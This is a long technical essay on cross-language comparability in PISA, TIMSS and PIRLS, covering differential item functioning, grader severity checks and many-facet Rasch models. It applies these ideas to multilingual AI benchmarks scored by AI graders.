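PISA leaves more of this decision to a statistical rule. OECD's *PISA 2022 Technical Report* (2023) explains that analysts divided students who took the 2022 computer-based tests in mathematics, reading and science into 116 country-by-language groups. Spain alone tested in five languages. The analysts used the two-parameter model, with an extension for items that allow partial credit, and began by assuming that each item had the same difficulty and discrimination in nearly every group. These common parameters were PISA's anchor. Trend items kept their values from earlier rounds, including any that were already specific to one group.

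The analysts then check how well the parameters fit each group. Let p_obs(θ) be the proportion of students in group g with ability θ who answer an item correctly, p_exp(θ) the proportion that the model predicts, and f_g(θ) the distribution of ability in the group. The mean deviation (MD) and the root mean square deviation (RMSD) are

MD = ∫ [p_obs(θ) − p_exp(θ)] f_g(θ) dθ

RMSD = √( ∫ [p_obs(θ) − p_exp(θ)]² f_g(θ) dθ )

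MD is the average difference between the observed and predicted curves, with more weight on the ability levels where the group has more students. RMSD squares the differences first, so positive and negative ones can't cancel. Here are two invented items in a group with three levels of ability:

| Ability | Share of group | Predicted % right | Item A, observed | Item B, observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
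| Low | 30% | 40 | 25 | 60 |
| Middle | 40% | 60 | 45 | 60 |
| High | 30% | 80 | 65 | 60 |
| **MD** | | | −0.15 | 0 |
| **RMSD** | | | 0.15 | 0.15 |

Item A is 15 points harder than predicted at every level, and both statistics detect this. Item B is as hard as predicted on average, so its MD is zero, but it no longer distinguishes weak students from strong ones, which only the RMSD detects. The RMSD therefore responds to both uniform and non-uniform DIF, while the sign of the MD indicates whether an item is harder or easier than predicted.

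In 2022, the analysts first dropped an item from any group where its RMSD was above 0.4, which was rare. They then gave an item its own parameters in any group where it fitted badly and re-estimated the model, repeating both steps with a gradually lower threshold, down to 0.12. A group needed at least 250 responses to an item to get these *group-specific* parameters. If several groups deviated in the same direction, the software first tried one shared set of parameters for them. The analysts also dropped an item from a group if its RMSD stayed above 0.18 even with group-specific parameters, or if the estimates were extreme.

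The OECD chose 0.12 because an internal study found that it best balanced good fit with a large number of common items. The threshold is fairly loose, since an item can be 11 percentage points harder in one language at every level of ability and still count as comparable. In the middle of the scale, that gap is almost half a logit, which ETS would class as moderate DIF if it were statistically significant.

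Grouping by country and language can also help explain a misfit, although the RMSD rule treats misfits the same way whatever their cause. If an item is unexpectedly hard for German speakers in Germany, Austria and Switzerland but not for French speakers in Switzerland, the German wording is a likely cause. If it is unexpectedly hard for both Swiss groups but not for students in Germany, the cause is more likely to be something in Swiss schools.

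OECD's *Are PISA mathematics scores comparable across countries and languages?* reports that more than 85% of the mathematics items kept their international parameters in 115 of 125 groups. OECD also publishes the RMSD values and item parameters for each country and language, so outsiders can see which items were exceptions in each group.

It isn't yet clear whether the same rules applied in the 2025 round. The OECD says the Australian Council for Educational Research managed the scaling, but the OECD still listed the technical report as forthcoming when it published the results in 2026. It also warned that the results might need adjusting as new evidence on their comparability emerged.

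### Viet Nam and Jordan

In 2022, two countries had too many exceptions to ignore. One was Viet Nam, which took the test on paper. Of its 87 reading items, 35 (40%) needed their own parameters, or 34 according to another annex to the same OECD volume. That left about 52 items to connect Viet Nam's reading scores with everyone else's. OECD judged that this link was not strong and published the scores with an annotation.

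Fifty-two items would be enough if we knew that they worked the same way in Vietnamese as in other languages. But when 40% of a test works differently in one language, it is harder to trust the other 60%, and the "common" items may just be those whose shifts were close to the average. Viet Nam did not have this problem in mathematics or science, which fits the idea that reading depends more on the language of the test, though the OECD does not give a cause.

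Jordan's switch from paper to computers meant that its students' answers in reading and science no longer fitted the old parameters. To place Jordan's 2022 results firmly on the international scale, OECD had to give most of the trend items new parameters. A difference between Jordan's 2018 and 2022 scores could then come from the new parameters instead of a change in what students know, so OECD reported Jordan's trend only for mathematics.

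Jordan had to choose between comparing its scores with its own past results and comparing them with other countries' results. Scores based on the old parameters allow the first comparison, and scores based on the international parameters allow the second. When the two sets of parameters differ, as they can after any change in how students take a test, no single score is good for both.

### What makes a translated item harder or easier

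A fit statistic doesn't explain why an item works differently across languages. Avi Allalouf, Ronald Hambleton and Stephen Sireci looked for reasons in a 1999 study of Israel's university entrance test. They compared verbal items in the original Hebrew with their Russian translations and found DIF in 34% of the items. It affected 65% of the analogies (in which test-takers find two words related in the same way as a given pair) and 45% of the sentence completions.

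They traced the DIF to four main causes. Some words were more common, and so easier, in one language than in the other. Some items changed format, for example when a sentence had to be rearranged to suit Russian grammar. Some topics were more familiar to one group. And some translations changed an item's meaning. Only the last cause is clearly a translator's mistake. Analogies are probably so vulnerable because they consist of a few isolated words. If one of those words has no equally common counterpart in Russian, there is no surrounding text to help.

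Most of the analogies with DIF were easier in Russian. A translator may replace a rare Hebrew word with a common Russian one, or choose a word that makes the intended relationship more obvious. Translation can therefore make items easier as well as harder, and can give the target language an undeserved advantage. But much of the difficulty of these verbal items comes from the choice of words, so a translated mathematics test should show less DIF.

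Differences in schooling can produce DIF even when the translation is perfect. If a country doesn't teach a topic, its students may do worse on items about that topic than their other answers would predict, and in the data this could look exactly like a mistranslation. For PISA 2022, the OECD asked national experts whether the competences in each mathematics item were part of their country's curriculum. On average, they rated 86% of the items as standard material and 3% as not in the curriculum.

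### The dispute over misfitting items

Svend Kreiner and Karl Bang Christensen argued in 2014 that DIF undermined PISA's rankings. They reanalyzed the reading data from 2006, when PISA still used the Rasch model, and found strong evidence that the model did not fit and very strong evidence of DIF between countries. They compared the official ranking with rankings based on subsets of items and on models that allowed for some of the DIF. They concluded that the data did not support the claim that the rankings were robust.

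Since the 2015 round, PISA has changed its method to let items differ in discrimination and to allow group-specific parameters. This partly answers Kreiner and Christensen, because the model no longer forces a badly fitting item to have the same difficulty everywhere. *Theoretical considerations on scaling methodology in PISA*, an OECD working paper, also gives theoretical support for the robustness of the scale as more countries join, but stresses that analysts need to check the fit in sub-populations.

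OECD argues that this approach, called partial invariance, is better than the alternatives. Analysts would misjudge a group's students if they kept the common parameters for an item that doesn't fit that group, and would lose information about those students if they deleted the item. According to the technical report, group-specific parameters reduce measurement error "without introducing bias".

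Alexander Robitzsch and Oliver Lüdtke object that giving an item its own parameters in one country in effect removes it from the comparison with other countries. If an item has its own difficulty for Viet Nam, the model can fit Vietnamese students' results by adjusting that difficulty instead of their average ability, so the item can't help determine the country's average. The item still helps show which Vietnamese students read better than others, so it does preserve information, as the OECD wants, but only about differences within the country.

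The OECD agrees that items with group-specific parameters "no longer contribute to the international set of comparable responses". The disagreement is about whether they should contribute.

In a hypothetical test of ten items with equal discriminations, the Swahili group performs 0.5 logits below the English group on eight items and 1.5 logits below on the other two. Using the same parameters in both languages for all ten items gives an estimated ability gap of about 0.7 logits. Giving those two items their own parameters in Swahili reduces the estimated gap to 0.5.

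If a translator garbled the two items, 0.5 is the better answer. But if both items are about probability, which schools in the Swahili group's country don't teach, then these students know less of what the test covers, and 0.5 makes the gap look too small. The OECD says that PISA is not intended to measure only what students learn from the school curriculum, which suggests that gaps in the curriculum should count. Yet the RMSD rule would exclude the two items in both cases, since it depends only on the size of the misfit. The claim "without introducing bias" is true only if the cause of the misfit is irrelevant to what PISA is supposed to measure.

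Partial invariance also means that different pairs of countries share different sets of items. If items 1 and 2 have their own parameters in one country and items 9 and 10 have their own in another, only items 3 to 8 link the two countries directly. Robitzsch and Lüdtke regard this as a threat to validity, because a statistical cut-off, rather than the test's designers, determines what each pair of countries is compared on.

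They prefer to keep the common parameters and treat DIF as a source of uncertainty. In their view, the ten items are a sample of the questions the test could have contained, so a different ten might have produced a different gap. In the example, the gaps on the ten items have a standard deviation of 0.42. Dividing by the square root of ten gives a standard error of 0.13, and a 95% confidence interval for the average gap of roughly 0.4 to 1.0 logits. The OECD's margins of error cover student sampling, measurement error and the linking of one round to another, but not the uncertainty from the choice of items.

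Robitzsch and Lüdtke seem to have the stronger argument about what partial invariance does to a comparison, but their approach also has a drawback. If a translator dropped a "not", removing the item is better than keeping it and widening the confidence interval. TIMSS looks for an error in the translation records before removing an item, which avoids both problems when it finds one. If it finds none, someone still has to decide whether the unexplained difference belongs in the score.

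For most countries in PISA, this decision probably matters little. In an extreme case, where 15% of the items have their own parameters and each is a full logit harder, excluding them changes the average by 0.15 logits, or about 4 percentage points on an item that half the students get right. If some items were harder and others easier, the effect would be smaller. But neighboring countries in a ranking are often closer together than that, and in a case like Viet Nam's reading test, where 40% of the items are in question, the decision could easily matter more than the sampling error.

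## How do international tests check that graders in different languages are equally strict?

Even a perfectly translated item can produce lower scores in one language if the graders are stricter there. A grader's severity is how much lower they score answers than other graders score answers of the same quality. If people grade every item and one language's team is severe by the same amount on every item, scores in that language shift uniformly, which DIF analysis can't detect.

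PISA and TIMSS limit differences in strictness between graders by having computers do most of the scoring. *Automated and Human Scoring in TIMSS*, by Bookbinder, Tyack and colleagues, reports that computers scored about 80% of the items in TIMSS 2023. The scoring scripts convert other numeral systems and reconcile decimal points with decimal commas, the two things the MGSM script got wrong. People graded the remaining items, whose answers were mostly typed words, equations and free drawings. The OECD reports that about a third of the PISA 2022 items in mathematics, reading and science were open-ended.

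### Scoring guides and training

Every constructed-response item in TIMSS has a scoring guide, which lists the criteria for each score and gives examples of student answers. Many examples show the minimum that still earns credit, since a ten-year-old may understand why a puddle disappears without being able to explain it fully. The item developers test the guides on answers from a small pilot in English-speaking countries and add some of the ambiguous answers as examples.

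The first examples are therefore in English, and a Swahili answer may be borderline in a way that no English answer is. Lelièvre and her colleagues had a similar problem when their answer key lacked valid Swahili answers. Countries can add examples from their own students, but each country then makes its own decision about how the guide applies to those examples.

Representatives of each country attend an international training session. In 2023 the session for the main survey covered 12 fourth-grade and 25 eighth-grade items. Participants heard why each example answer deserved its score, graded practice answers on their own, and discussed the results. The trainers told them to judge the mathematics or science and ignore grammar, punctuation and spelling. The participants then trained the graders in their own countries.

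A misunderstanding at this stage can affect grading across a whole country. Suppose a Swahili-speaking trainer decides that the everyday word for "dry up" is too vague to count as "evaporate". The graders they train will all reject answers that use it, including many that an English grader would have accepted in translation.

PISA uses similar training. After the 2022 round, the experts who reviewed data quality stressed that attendance was important, because many participants had missed meetings or not run their field trial as planned.

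### Three agreement studies in TIMSS

TIMSS checks the grading by having graders score some answers again. Tyack, Fishbein and colleagues (2025), in *Reviewing the TIMSS Achievement Data*, give the average agreement for 2023. The ranges cover two subjects and two grades:

| Study | Answers per item | Whose scores it compares | Average agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Within a country | 200 from the country's own students | Two graders from that country | 94–97% |
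| Over time | 200 from the country's students in 2019 | The 2019 graders and the 2023 graders | 88–96% |
| Across countries | 200 in English, from 2019 | Graders from different countries who read English | 83–94% |

The within-country study covers every human-graded item. Staff looked more closely at any item with less than 75% agreement in a country, and considered deleting it from that country's data if agreement was below 60%.

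The study of grading over time also uses answers in the students' own language, but it compares graders only with earlier graders in the same language. If the Swahili team rejected "dry up" in 2019 and the current team also rejects it, agreement will be high.

Only the cross-country study compares teams from different countries. It covered ten items in fourth grade and nine in eighth. Graders from 52 countries took part in the fourth-grade study, which makes 1,326 pairs of countries and up to 265,200 comparisons per item, but these comparisons all use the same 200 answers.

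Averages can also hide items that are hard to grade consistently. In TIMSS 2015, cross-country agreement was at least 91% on every fourth-grade mathematics item in the study. Agreement on the eighth-grade science items averaged 83% but ranged from 98% down to 52%, close to the 50% expected if two people graded a right-or-wrong item by tossing coins.

### Multiple coding in PISA

In the 2015 round of PISA, several graders (PISA calls them "coders") in each country independently scored the same 100 randomly chosen answers to each human-graded item. PISA expected them to agree on at least 85% of the answers to each item and at least 92% across each subject. In science, they agreed on an average of 94.2%.

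To compare countries, two bilingual graders from each country also scored ten English answers to each item. Average agreement in science was 93.6% for items from earlier rounds and 93.1% for new ones. Ten answers per item are enough to estimate average agreement across many items and countries, but too few to judge how one country graded one item, because a single disagreement lowers agreement by ten percentage points. PISA raised the number of answers per item to 30 in 2018.

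The 2022 round kept the basic design. At least two graders scored some or all of the answers to each human-graded item, and the OECD evaluated the graders' reliability within and across countries.

### What the English check leaves out

The Progress in International Reading Literacy Study (PIRLS) tests fourth-graders' reading every five years in more than 50 countries. The Boston College research center that directs TIMSS also directs PIRLS and uses the same kind of cross-country check for it. In the PIRLS check, graders who read English well score 200 English answers per item.

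In PIRLS 2021, agreement was only 0.768 on one item, which asked students to make a simple inference from a text and was worth up to two points. On average, graders from two different countries would have given different scores to almost one in four of the same English answers.

Such a low figure shows that the scoring guide leaves too much room for interpretation. But a high figure is much weaker evidence about grading in other languages. The English answers contain no Swahili word for "dry up", so the Swahili graders could agree perfectly with everyone else and still reject that word when they grade their own students. They might also be more lenient in English, where they are less sure what a child's odd phrasing means. The check leaves out graders who don't read English.

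Tyack and colleagues acknowledge that the check can't establish how reliable grading is in every language. A direct comparison would require graders who read both languages well enough to judge a child's explanation in each, and few people can do that in, for example, Lithuanian and Arabic. In most countries, the cross-country exercise also comes too late to retrain a team that has misunderstood the guide, because it takes place right after the other grading is finished.

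### Why agreement does not mean equal severity

Suppose an English team and a Swahili team grade the same 200 answers and agree on 180 of them, or 90%. If each team is stricter on ten of the other 20, their average scores are the same. If the Swahili team is stricter on all 20, its average is ten percentage points lower. The agreement rate is 90% in both cases, so an evaluator also needs to know how often each team was stricter.

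Agreement still limits how much severity can differ, because on right-or-wrong items two teams' average scores can't differ by more than the share of answers on which they disagree. With cross-country agreement of 83–94% in TIMSS, an average pair of countries differed in severity by at most 6 to 17 percentage points on the English answers. People grade only about a fifth of the items, so even if that difference held on all human-graded items, it would change a country's overall percentage by only about 1 to 3.5 points. On an AI benchmark where every answer goes to a grader, the same difference would carry over in full to the overall score.

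This limit applies only to the answers that both teams graded. When two members of the same Swahili team agree on 97% of the Swahili answers, their severity can differ by at most three points, but both could be far stricter than the English team. Statistical models can estimate each grader's severity separately, but comparing graders who work in different languages still requires some link between them.

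The OECD set a more informative standard for judges who scored answers to the PISA 2022 creative-thinking test in their national languages. The two judges' scores had to correlate above 0.75, and their averages had to differ by less than one point. The second condition matters because the scores would correlate perfectly even if one judge always gave a point less than the other. But both judges had to be fluent in the local culture, so they may have shared a leniency toward local ways of answering, which comparing their scores would not reveal.

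### Translating the answers and scoring them again

If few people can read answers in both languages, a machine could translate them all into English. Researchers at the Boston College center tried this with fourth-graders' answers to six science items from TIMSS 2019. The answers came from eight countries, were written in six languages (Chinese, English, French, German, Korean and Turkish), and were only a few words long.

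The researchers translated the answers with Google Translate and with GPT-3.5, an early ChatGPT model. They then trained a neural network on 80% of the answers and their human scores, and tested it on the rest. The network's only input was which words each answer contained. Because it learned from all countries together, its scores roughly reflected the graders' average standard. If one country's graders consistently scored answers higher than the network did, they might have been too lenient.

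With the GPT translations, the network agreed with the graders on more than 85% of answers for every item and country, with one exception. Its average kappa was 0.80, where 0 means chance agreement and 1 means perfect agreement. On average, it was only slightly stricter than the graders.

The exception was an item about rust in a Chinese-speaking country, where the graders and the network agreed on 77% of the answers and the graders marked 16 percentage points more of them correct than the network did. Many children had written the second syllable of the word for "rust" with a wrong character that sounded the same or similar. The graders accepted these answers, but the network rejected them. Such answers made up 44% of the disagreements, or about a tenth of all the answers tested.

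It isn't clear who was right. The TIMSS trainers' 2023 instruction to ignore spelling would seem to favor the graders, but native speakers told the researchers that graders might differ on whether to accept such answers. The researchers would not have found this problem through an English check or by measuring agreement within the country, which was perfect on every constructed-response item for that grade. They suspected that the graders there had discussed their scores, which the rules forbid.

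The network also made clear mistakes. The answer to one item was "sieve", but children also wrote "colander", "strainer" or "bucket with holes". Human graders accepted these, but the network had seen some of the words too rarely to learn that they were correct. If correct answers vary more in wording in one language, its graders will look more lenient than the network.

Translation adds errors of its own. They can make the human grader seem too generous, if the software turns a misspelled but acceptable answer into nonsense, or too strict, if it repairs an answer that the grader was right to reject. Translation also corrected many spelling mistakes in the other languages while the English answers kept theirs, so the researchers corrected the spelling in the English answers too. They also gave GPT the question as context, which helps with misspelled words but might lead it to make a vague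 answer more precise than it was.

Bookbinder and colleagues describe a larger trial with 16 short-answer items for TIMSS 2023. Average agreement between the networks and the human graders ranged from 78% to 94%. If agreement on an item was unusually low in one country, subject experts read the translated answers and noted possible grading problems for the international item review. TIMSS used the machine scores only for this check and reported the human scores.

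This is a sensible use, because an expert can often see whether the translator, the network or the grader made the mistake. The overall agreement figures are less informative because of how the team chose translations. For each group of students with the same country and language, the team used ChatGPT instead of Google Translate if that raised agreement with the human graders by at least three percentage points. This may have selected the better translation, but it also favored whichever one made the graders look more accurate.

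### Comparing each answer with similar ones

In 2025, researchers at the same center tried a method that doesn't require training a network. They used the PIRLS item with agreement of 0.768 and another with 0.868, with about 29,000 answers from the 27 countries that took PIRLS 2021 on computers. GPT-4o, a later OpenAI model, translated the answers into English and corrected the spelling of those already in English. Another model turned each answer into a list of numbers representing its meaning. The researchers used these lists to find the three answers most similar to each one, then compared its human score with the majority score of those three, giving more weight to the more similar answers.

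| PIRLS item | Official agreement on 200 English answers | Agreement with similar answers |
|---|---|---|
| Finding information in the text | 0.868 | 0.881 |
| Simple inference | 0.768 | 0.755 |

The figures are close, and the new method covers answers in every language, not just 200 in English. But the official figure compares different graders on the same answer, while the new one compares the scores of different answers. Two answers can be similar in meaning without deserving the same score, especially when a single detail separates one point from two.

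The researchers also tried 28 combinations of settings on these same two items and chose one partly to maximize agreement. With the chosen settings, two of the three neighbors were usually enough for a majority. When the threshold effectively required all three to agree, the figure for the inference item fell to 0.509. The two close matches are therefore weak evidence that the method would reproduce official figures elsewhere.

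Comparing an answer's score with its neighbors' scores can reveal severity only if the neighbors come from other countries. If the three answers most similar to a Lithuanian one are also Lithuanian, the scores from a severe Lithuanian team will agree with each other. Calculating agreement separately for each country and language, as the researchers suggest, doesn't solve this problem by itself. Even with neighbors from other countries, one would still have to check whether the team's scores were mostly above or below the neighbors' scores.

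The translation step could also hide differences. GPT-4o received the reading passage, the question and the scoring guide along with each answer, so its translations may have brought vague answers closer to the guide's wording.

*Reconceptualizing Scoring Reliability Through Linguistic Similarity* (2025) also aims to extend reliability estimates beyond small double-scored samples. The two PIRLS items were due to return in PIRLS 2026, which should show whether graders agree more on the inference item than they did in 2021.

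### Using machine-scored items as a yardstick

Another check compares students' results on human-graded items with their results on multiple-choice items, which a computer scores by the same rule in every language. If a country's graders are severe, its students should do worse on the human-graded items than their multiple-choice results would predict. This check needs neither translation nor bilingual graders.

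Researchers made this comparison for 59 countries in PISA 2015, using 58 human-graded and 126 machine-scored science items. Within each country, the abilities measured by the two sets correlated at 0.937 or higher, which suggests that both sets measure much the same thing. But a team that marked everyone down equally would not have lowered the correlation, so the country averages are more relevant. These were similar on the two sets except in the two lowest-performing countries.

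Those two countries may not have had severe graders either. In every country, students skipped human-graded items more often than machine-scored ones, by 1.6 to 18.4 percentage points. PISA counts a skipped item as wrong if the student answers a later one, so when many students skip human-graded items, the average on those items falls even if the grading is fair.

The researchers also estimated an effect for each of 640 graders. At first, nine graders looked severe, all from three low-performing countries. This pattern largely disappeared after the researchers accounted for students' results on the machine-scored items, so these graders had probably looked severe because their students were weaker. Most of the remaining effects were close to zero, and the most negative was −0.073 standard deviations per graded answer. But if that grader scored five of a student's answers, the student's estimated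 ability on the human-graded items would fall by more than a third of a standard deviation.

This comparison is probably better than the English check at detecting a large difference in severity, because it uses the answers that graders scored in their own languages. It treats the machine-scored items as anchors, so it assumes that the gap between students' scores on the two kinds of items would be the same in every country if all graders were equally strict. This assumption could fail in a country where schools rarely ask for written explanations. Students there would do worse on the human-graded items because they have less practice explaining, and their graders would look severe.

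## When can a statistical model separate the grader from the question and the test-taker?

The Rasch model has no term for the grader. *Many-faceted Rasch measurement* (Linacre, 1989) extends the model to include one. If graders score enough of the same answers, an evaluator can use the extended model to distinguish a severe grader from one who happened to receive weak answers. But the evaluator can't determine whether all the graders are more severe in Swahili than in English without information from outside the scores.

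### The many-facet Rasch model

A *facet* is anything that systematically affects scores, such as the test-takers, the items or the graders. For items marked right or wrong, the model is

ln(odds of being marked right) = θₙ − δᵢ − αⱼ

where θₙ is the ability of test-taker n, δᵢ the difficulty of item i and αⱼ the severity of grader j, all in logits. Suppose a test-taker of ability 1.0 answers an item of difficulty 0.2. A grader of average severity (0) will mark the answer right with a probability of 69%. With a grader of severity 0.5 the probability is 57%, and with one of severity −0.5 it is 79%.

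If an item has several score points, the model compares each score with the one below it:

ln(P(score k) / P(score k − 1)) = θₙ − δᵢ − αⱼ − τₖ

The threshold τₖ is the extra difficulty of getting from k − 1 points to k. Suppose the first three terms add up to 0.3 and the thresholds are −1 for the first point and 1 for the second. The odds of getting one point instead of none are 3.7 to 1, and the odds of getting two instead of one are 1 to 2.

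Thomas Eckes applied the model to essays from an exam in German as a foreign language, in a chapter of the Council of Europe's *Reference Supplement to the Manual for Relating Language Examinations* (2009). The 18 graders were extensively trained, but their severities still ranged from −2.24 to 2.40 logits, a range about a third as wide as that of the test-takers' abilities. Their average marks were a poor guide to severity. Graders 10 and 14 gave nearly the same average mark, 3.48 and 3.45, but their severities were −1.02 and 1.83. Grader 10 was lenient but had received weaker essays. The model can separate these effects because graders share some essays with colleagues, who in turn share essays with others.

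The model assumes that graders differ only in severity. *A Differential Index Measuring Rater's Capability in Educational Assessment* (Wang, Wu and Qiu, 2025) points out that it assumes every grader, however strict, is more likely to pass a better student. It also assumes that all graders are equally consistent. A grader who reads Swahili poorly may violate both assumptions by rejecting good answers and accepting bad ones, and a single severity value can't describe that pattern. Some extensions of the model give each grader a discrimination parameter, like the one for items. *Dynamic Extended Generalized Many-Facet Rasch Model* (Mignemi, Martinková and Paganin, 2026) also lets a grader's severity vary between test-takers and depend on the answer the grader scored just before.

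### A different severity in each language

Graders are *crossed* with languages if each of them grades in every language, and *nested* if each grades in only one. With crossed graders, an analyst can check whether a grader's severity changes with the language. Eckes shows how to do this for male and female test-takers, and the same equation works for languages:

ln(odds of being marked right) = θₙ − δᵢ − αⱼ − γ_g − φⱼ_g

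Here γ_g is the average effect of language g on the scores, and φⱼ_g is grader j's extra severity in that language, beyond the average effect and the grader's general severity. Psychometricians call a nonzero φ *differential rater functioning*, the grader counterpart of differential item functioning.

The analyst first estimates all the other terms, then holds them fixed and estimates φ. Dividing φ by its standard error gives a test statistic, and values beyond ±2 deserve attention. For example, if a grader's φ in Swahili is 0.35 with a standard error of 0.12, the statistic is 2.9.

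Eckes found that even trained graders don't have one fixed severity. He tested whether each of the 18 graders was equally severe on three criteria: overall impression, treatment of the task and language. Of the 54 combinations of grader and criterion, ten had a test statistic of at least 2 in absolute value, while about three would be expected by chance. If a grader's severity can change between criteria within one essay, it could easily change between languages.

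But φ describes only how graders differ from each other. The gap between the languages goes into γ, which combines the effects of a weaker model, harder items and any strictness the graders share.

### Three explanations for one number

Suppose the model's average performance is 1.0 logits in English and 0.4 in Swahili, which on an average item means scores of 73% and 60%. Performance here is ability minus the average difficulty of the items minus the average severity of the graders. If we set difficulty and severity to zero in English, many combinations produce the Swahili result:

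| Explanation | Ability in Swahili | Added difficulty | Added severity | Performance in Swahili |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weaker model | 0.4 | 0 | 0 | 0.4 |
| Harder items | 1.0 | 0.6 | 0 | 0.4 |
| Harsher grading | 1.0 | 0 | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| Some of each | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.4 |
| Stronger model, with harder items and harsher grading | 1.2 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.4 |

The data show only that the three effects add up to 0.6, which is one equation with three unknowns. The evaluator needs two more facts to solve it. This is the same problem as with the uniformly harder test, but with one more possible cause.

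Users of Facets, the program Linacre wrote for these models, run into the same problem when one group of people performs only task X and another only task Y. Winsteps' *Subset connectedness*, a help page for the program, explains that shifting every estimate in one group by the same amount does not change how well the model fits. Facets warns about such disconnected data but still prints one of the infinitely many solutions, with standard errors and fit statistics that look normal.

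In a comparison between languages, the warning may not appear. If the same AI grader scores both languages and the analyst enters it as one grader, the program treats the data as connected. But the data are connected only by the assumption that the grader is equally severe in both languages. The same happens if the analyst enters each item and its translation as one item.

The result can also depend on a routine setting. Eckes set the average grader severity and the average criterion difficulty to zero, so that the scale had a fixed origin. An evaluator who did this separately for English and Swahili would attribute the whole gap of 0.6 to a difference in ability, whatever had caused it. Comparing raw percentages doesn't avoid the problem, because it implicitly treats all graders as equally severe (Winsteps help page, *Subset detection = Yes*).

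Linacre (2013), in *Disconnected Subsets, Guttman Patterns and Data Connectivity*, describes two common remedies. The analyst can assume that two groups of test-takers are equally able on average because they were randomly assigned, or that two groups of judges are equally lenient because they had the same training. He concedes that such assumptions are always partly arbitrary. They are harder to defend for language models. Assuming that a model is equally able in English and Swahili would presuppose the answer to the evaluator's question. An AI grader has probably seen far more English than Swahili in training, so there is little reason to expect it to be equally lenient in both.

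### What extra graders can and cannot show

Suppose three AI graders score the same answers in both languages. Measured performance is lower in Swahili by 0.5 logits with grader A, 0.6 with grader B and 0.7 with grader C. At least two accounts fit these results:

| Grader | Drop in measured performance | Added severity if the model and items explain 0.3 | Added severity if the model and items explain 0.6 |
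|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 0.2 | −0.1 |
| B | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0 |
| C | 0.7 | 0.4 | 0.1 |

In both accounts, C's severity increases by 0.2 logits more than A's, so the data identify the differences between graders. But the average added severity is 0.3 in one account and zero in the other. Adding any constant to every grader's φ in Swahili and subtracting it from γ changes no predictions. The usual estimates of φ average about zero across graders, which leaves any shared bias in γ.

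Adding a hundred graders would make the estimate of the average drop more precise, but it wouldn't help the analyst work out how to divide that drop. If every grader showed a drop of exactly 0.6 logits, every φ would be zero and the analyst would find no differential rater functioning, even though all the graders could be 0.6 logits too strict in Swahili.

Agreement among AI graders therefore can't rule out a shared bias. There is reason to expect one, because developers train these models on overlapping, mostly English text, and evaluators usually give them the same instructions and answer key. Using graders from different companies may reduce the bias but can't show that it is gone.

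Disagreement between graders is more informative. The drops for A and C differ by 0.2 logits, so at least one of these graders must have changed its severity by 0.1 or more. Even this comparison is impossible with nested graders.

### Variance components

Generalizability theory, which Lee Cronbach and his colleagues set out in a 1972 book, asks how much each facet contributes to the variation in scores. It doesn't estimate a severity for each grader. Peh, Dodgson and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed*, give its formula for how dependably a test compares test-takers:

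σ²ₚ / (σ²ₚ + σ²ₚᵢ/nᵢ + σ²ₚᵣ/nᵣ + σ²ₑ/(nᵢnᵣ))

Here σ²ₚ is the variance between test-takers, σ²ₚᵢ and σ²ₚᵣ are the variances due to test-takers' standing changing with the particular item and the particular grader, and σ²ₑ is the remaining variance. The counts nᵢ and nᵣ are the numbers of items and graders.

Suppose the four variances are 0.30, 0.60, 0.06 and 1.20. With 20 items and two graders, the coefficient is 0.30/0.39 = 0.77. Using either 100 items and two graders or 20 items and ten graders would raise it to 0.88, so an evaluator can choose whichever is cheaper.

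A high coefficient means that other items and graders of the same kind would produce similar comparisons between test-takers. It doesn't reveal a bias that all graders of that kind share. If every grader takes the same amount off every Swahili answer, the comparisons between models within Swahili stay the same, and so does the coefficient. The theory can help evaluators decide how many graders to use, but it doesn't solve the problem of the three unknowns.

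### Links between the languages

To divide the gap, an evaluator needs something that stays the same in both languages. Suppose that, of the 0.6 logits, 0.3 comes from harsher grading, 0.1 from harder items and 0.2 from a weaker model.

Evaluators can measure the grading with answers of known quality in both languages. For example, experts determine which of 200 English answers are correct, translators put all 200 into Swahili, and the AI graders score both versions. The answers are equally good in both languages, so if the graders' scores are 0.3 logits lower in Swahili, the grading is the cause. This difference includes any severity the graders share, which a comparison between graders would miss. The method can also reveal a grader that rejects good answers as often as it accepts bad ones, because the evaluator knows which answers are good.

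School testing uses a similar device, called a linking or linkage set. *Using Linkage Sets to Improve Connectedness in Rater Response Model Estimation* describes it as a collection of answers that most or all graders score. *Many-Facet Rasch Designs* (DeMars, Shapovalov and Hathcoat, 2023) recommends having all graders score the same linking set if most answers get only one grade. To connect two languages, the set has to exist in both.

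This link assumes that translation leaves the quality of an answer unchanged. It fails if the translator clarifies a vague answer or makes a clear one clumsy. The translated answers may also differ from what the model writes directly in Swahili. If AI graders struggle mainly with everyday phrasing that translators avoid, the link will underestimate how harshly they grade. The graders also need a sound Swahili question and answer key, or faults in the item will look like harsh grading.

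Small samples also make the estimate imprecise. If the graders accept about 70% of 200 answers, an analysis that treats the two language versions as separate samples gives a standard error of about 0.22 logits for the difference between languages, which is too large to detect an effect of 0.3 reliably. With 1,000 answers, the standard error falls to about 0.10. An analysis that compares the two versions of each answer can make it smaller.

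Bilingual human graders can also help show how strict the AI graders are in each language, using the model's actual answers. Suppose they score a sample in each language, and the AI graders are 0.1 logits stricter than the human graders in English and 0.4 logits stricter in Swahili. Relative to the human graders, the AI graders are then 0.3 logits stricter in Swahili than in English. The sample answers don't have to be equally good in the two languages, because each comparison is between graders of the same answers.

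This assumes that the bilingual graders are equally severe in both languages. They may be more forgiving in the language they know less well, or apply the standards of the schools where they learned each one. The ten shifts among Eckes's trained graders suggest that this is a serious concern. An evaluator can partly check the assumption by recruiting some bilingual graders who are stronger in Swahili and others who are stronger in English. If the two groups find different amounts of added severity, at least one group is applying different standards in the two languages. Agreement between them doesn't rule out a shift that both groups share.

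Items known to be equivalent in both languages can be used to estimate how much difficulty translation added. If the drop is 0.6 logits over the whole test but 0.5 on these anchor items, translation has made the test 0.1 logits harder on average. The 0.5 drop still combines the effects of a weaker model and harsher grading, so this link can supplement the other two but not replace them.

Using anchor items assumes that the anchors are equivalent and that the model's weakness and the graders' severity affect them as much as they affect other items. Sums written in numerals may be equivalent, but they also leave a grader little to misjudge. If graders add no severity on such items, the drop on them is only 0.2 logits, and the evaluator would attribute 0.4 logits of the gap to translation instead of 0.1. The same mistake can occur if the model is weaker in Swahili mainly on wordy questions.

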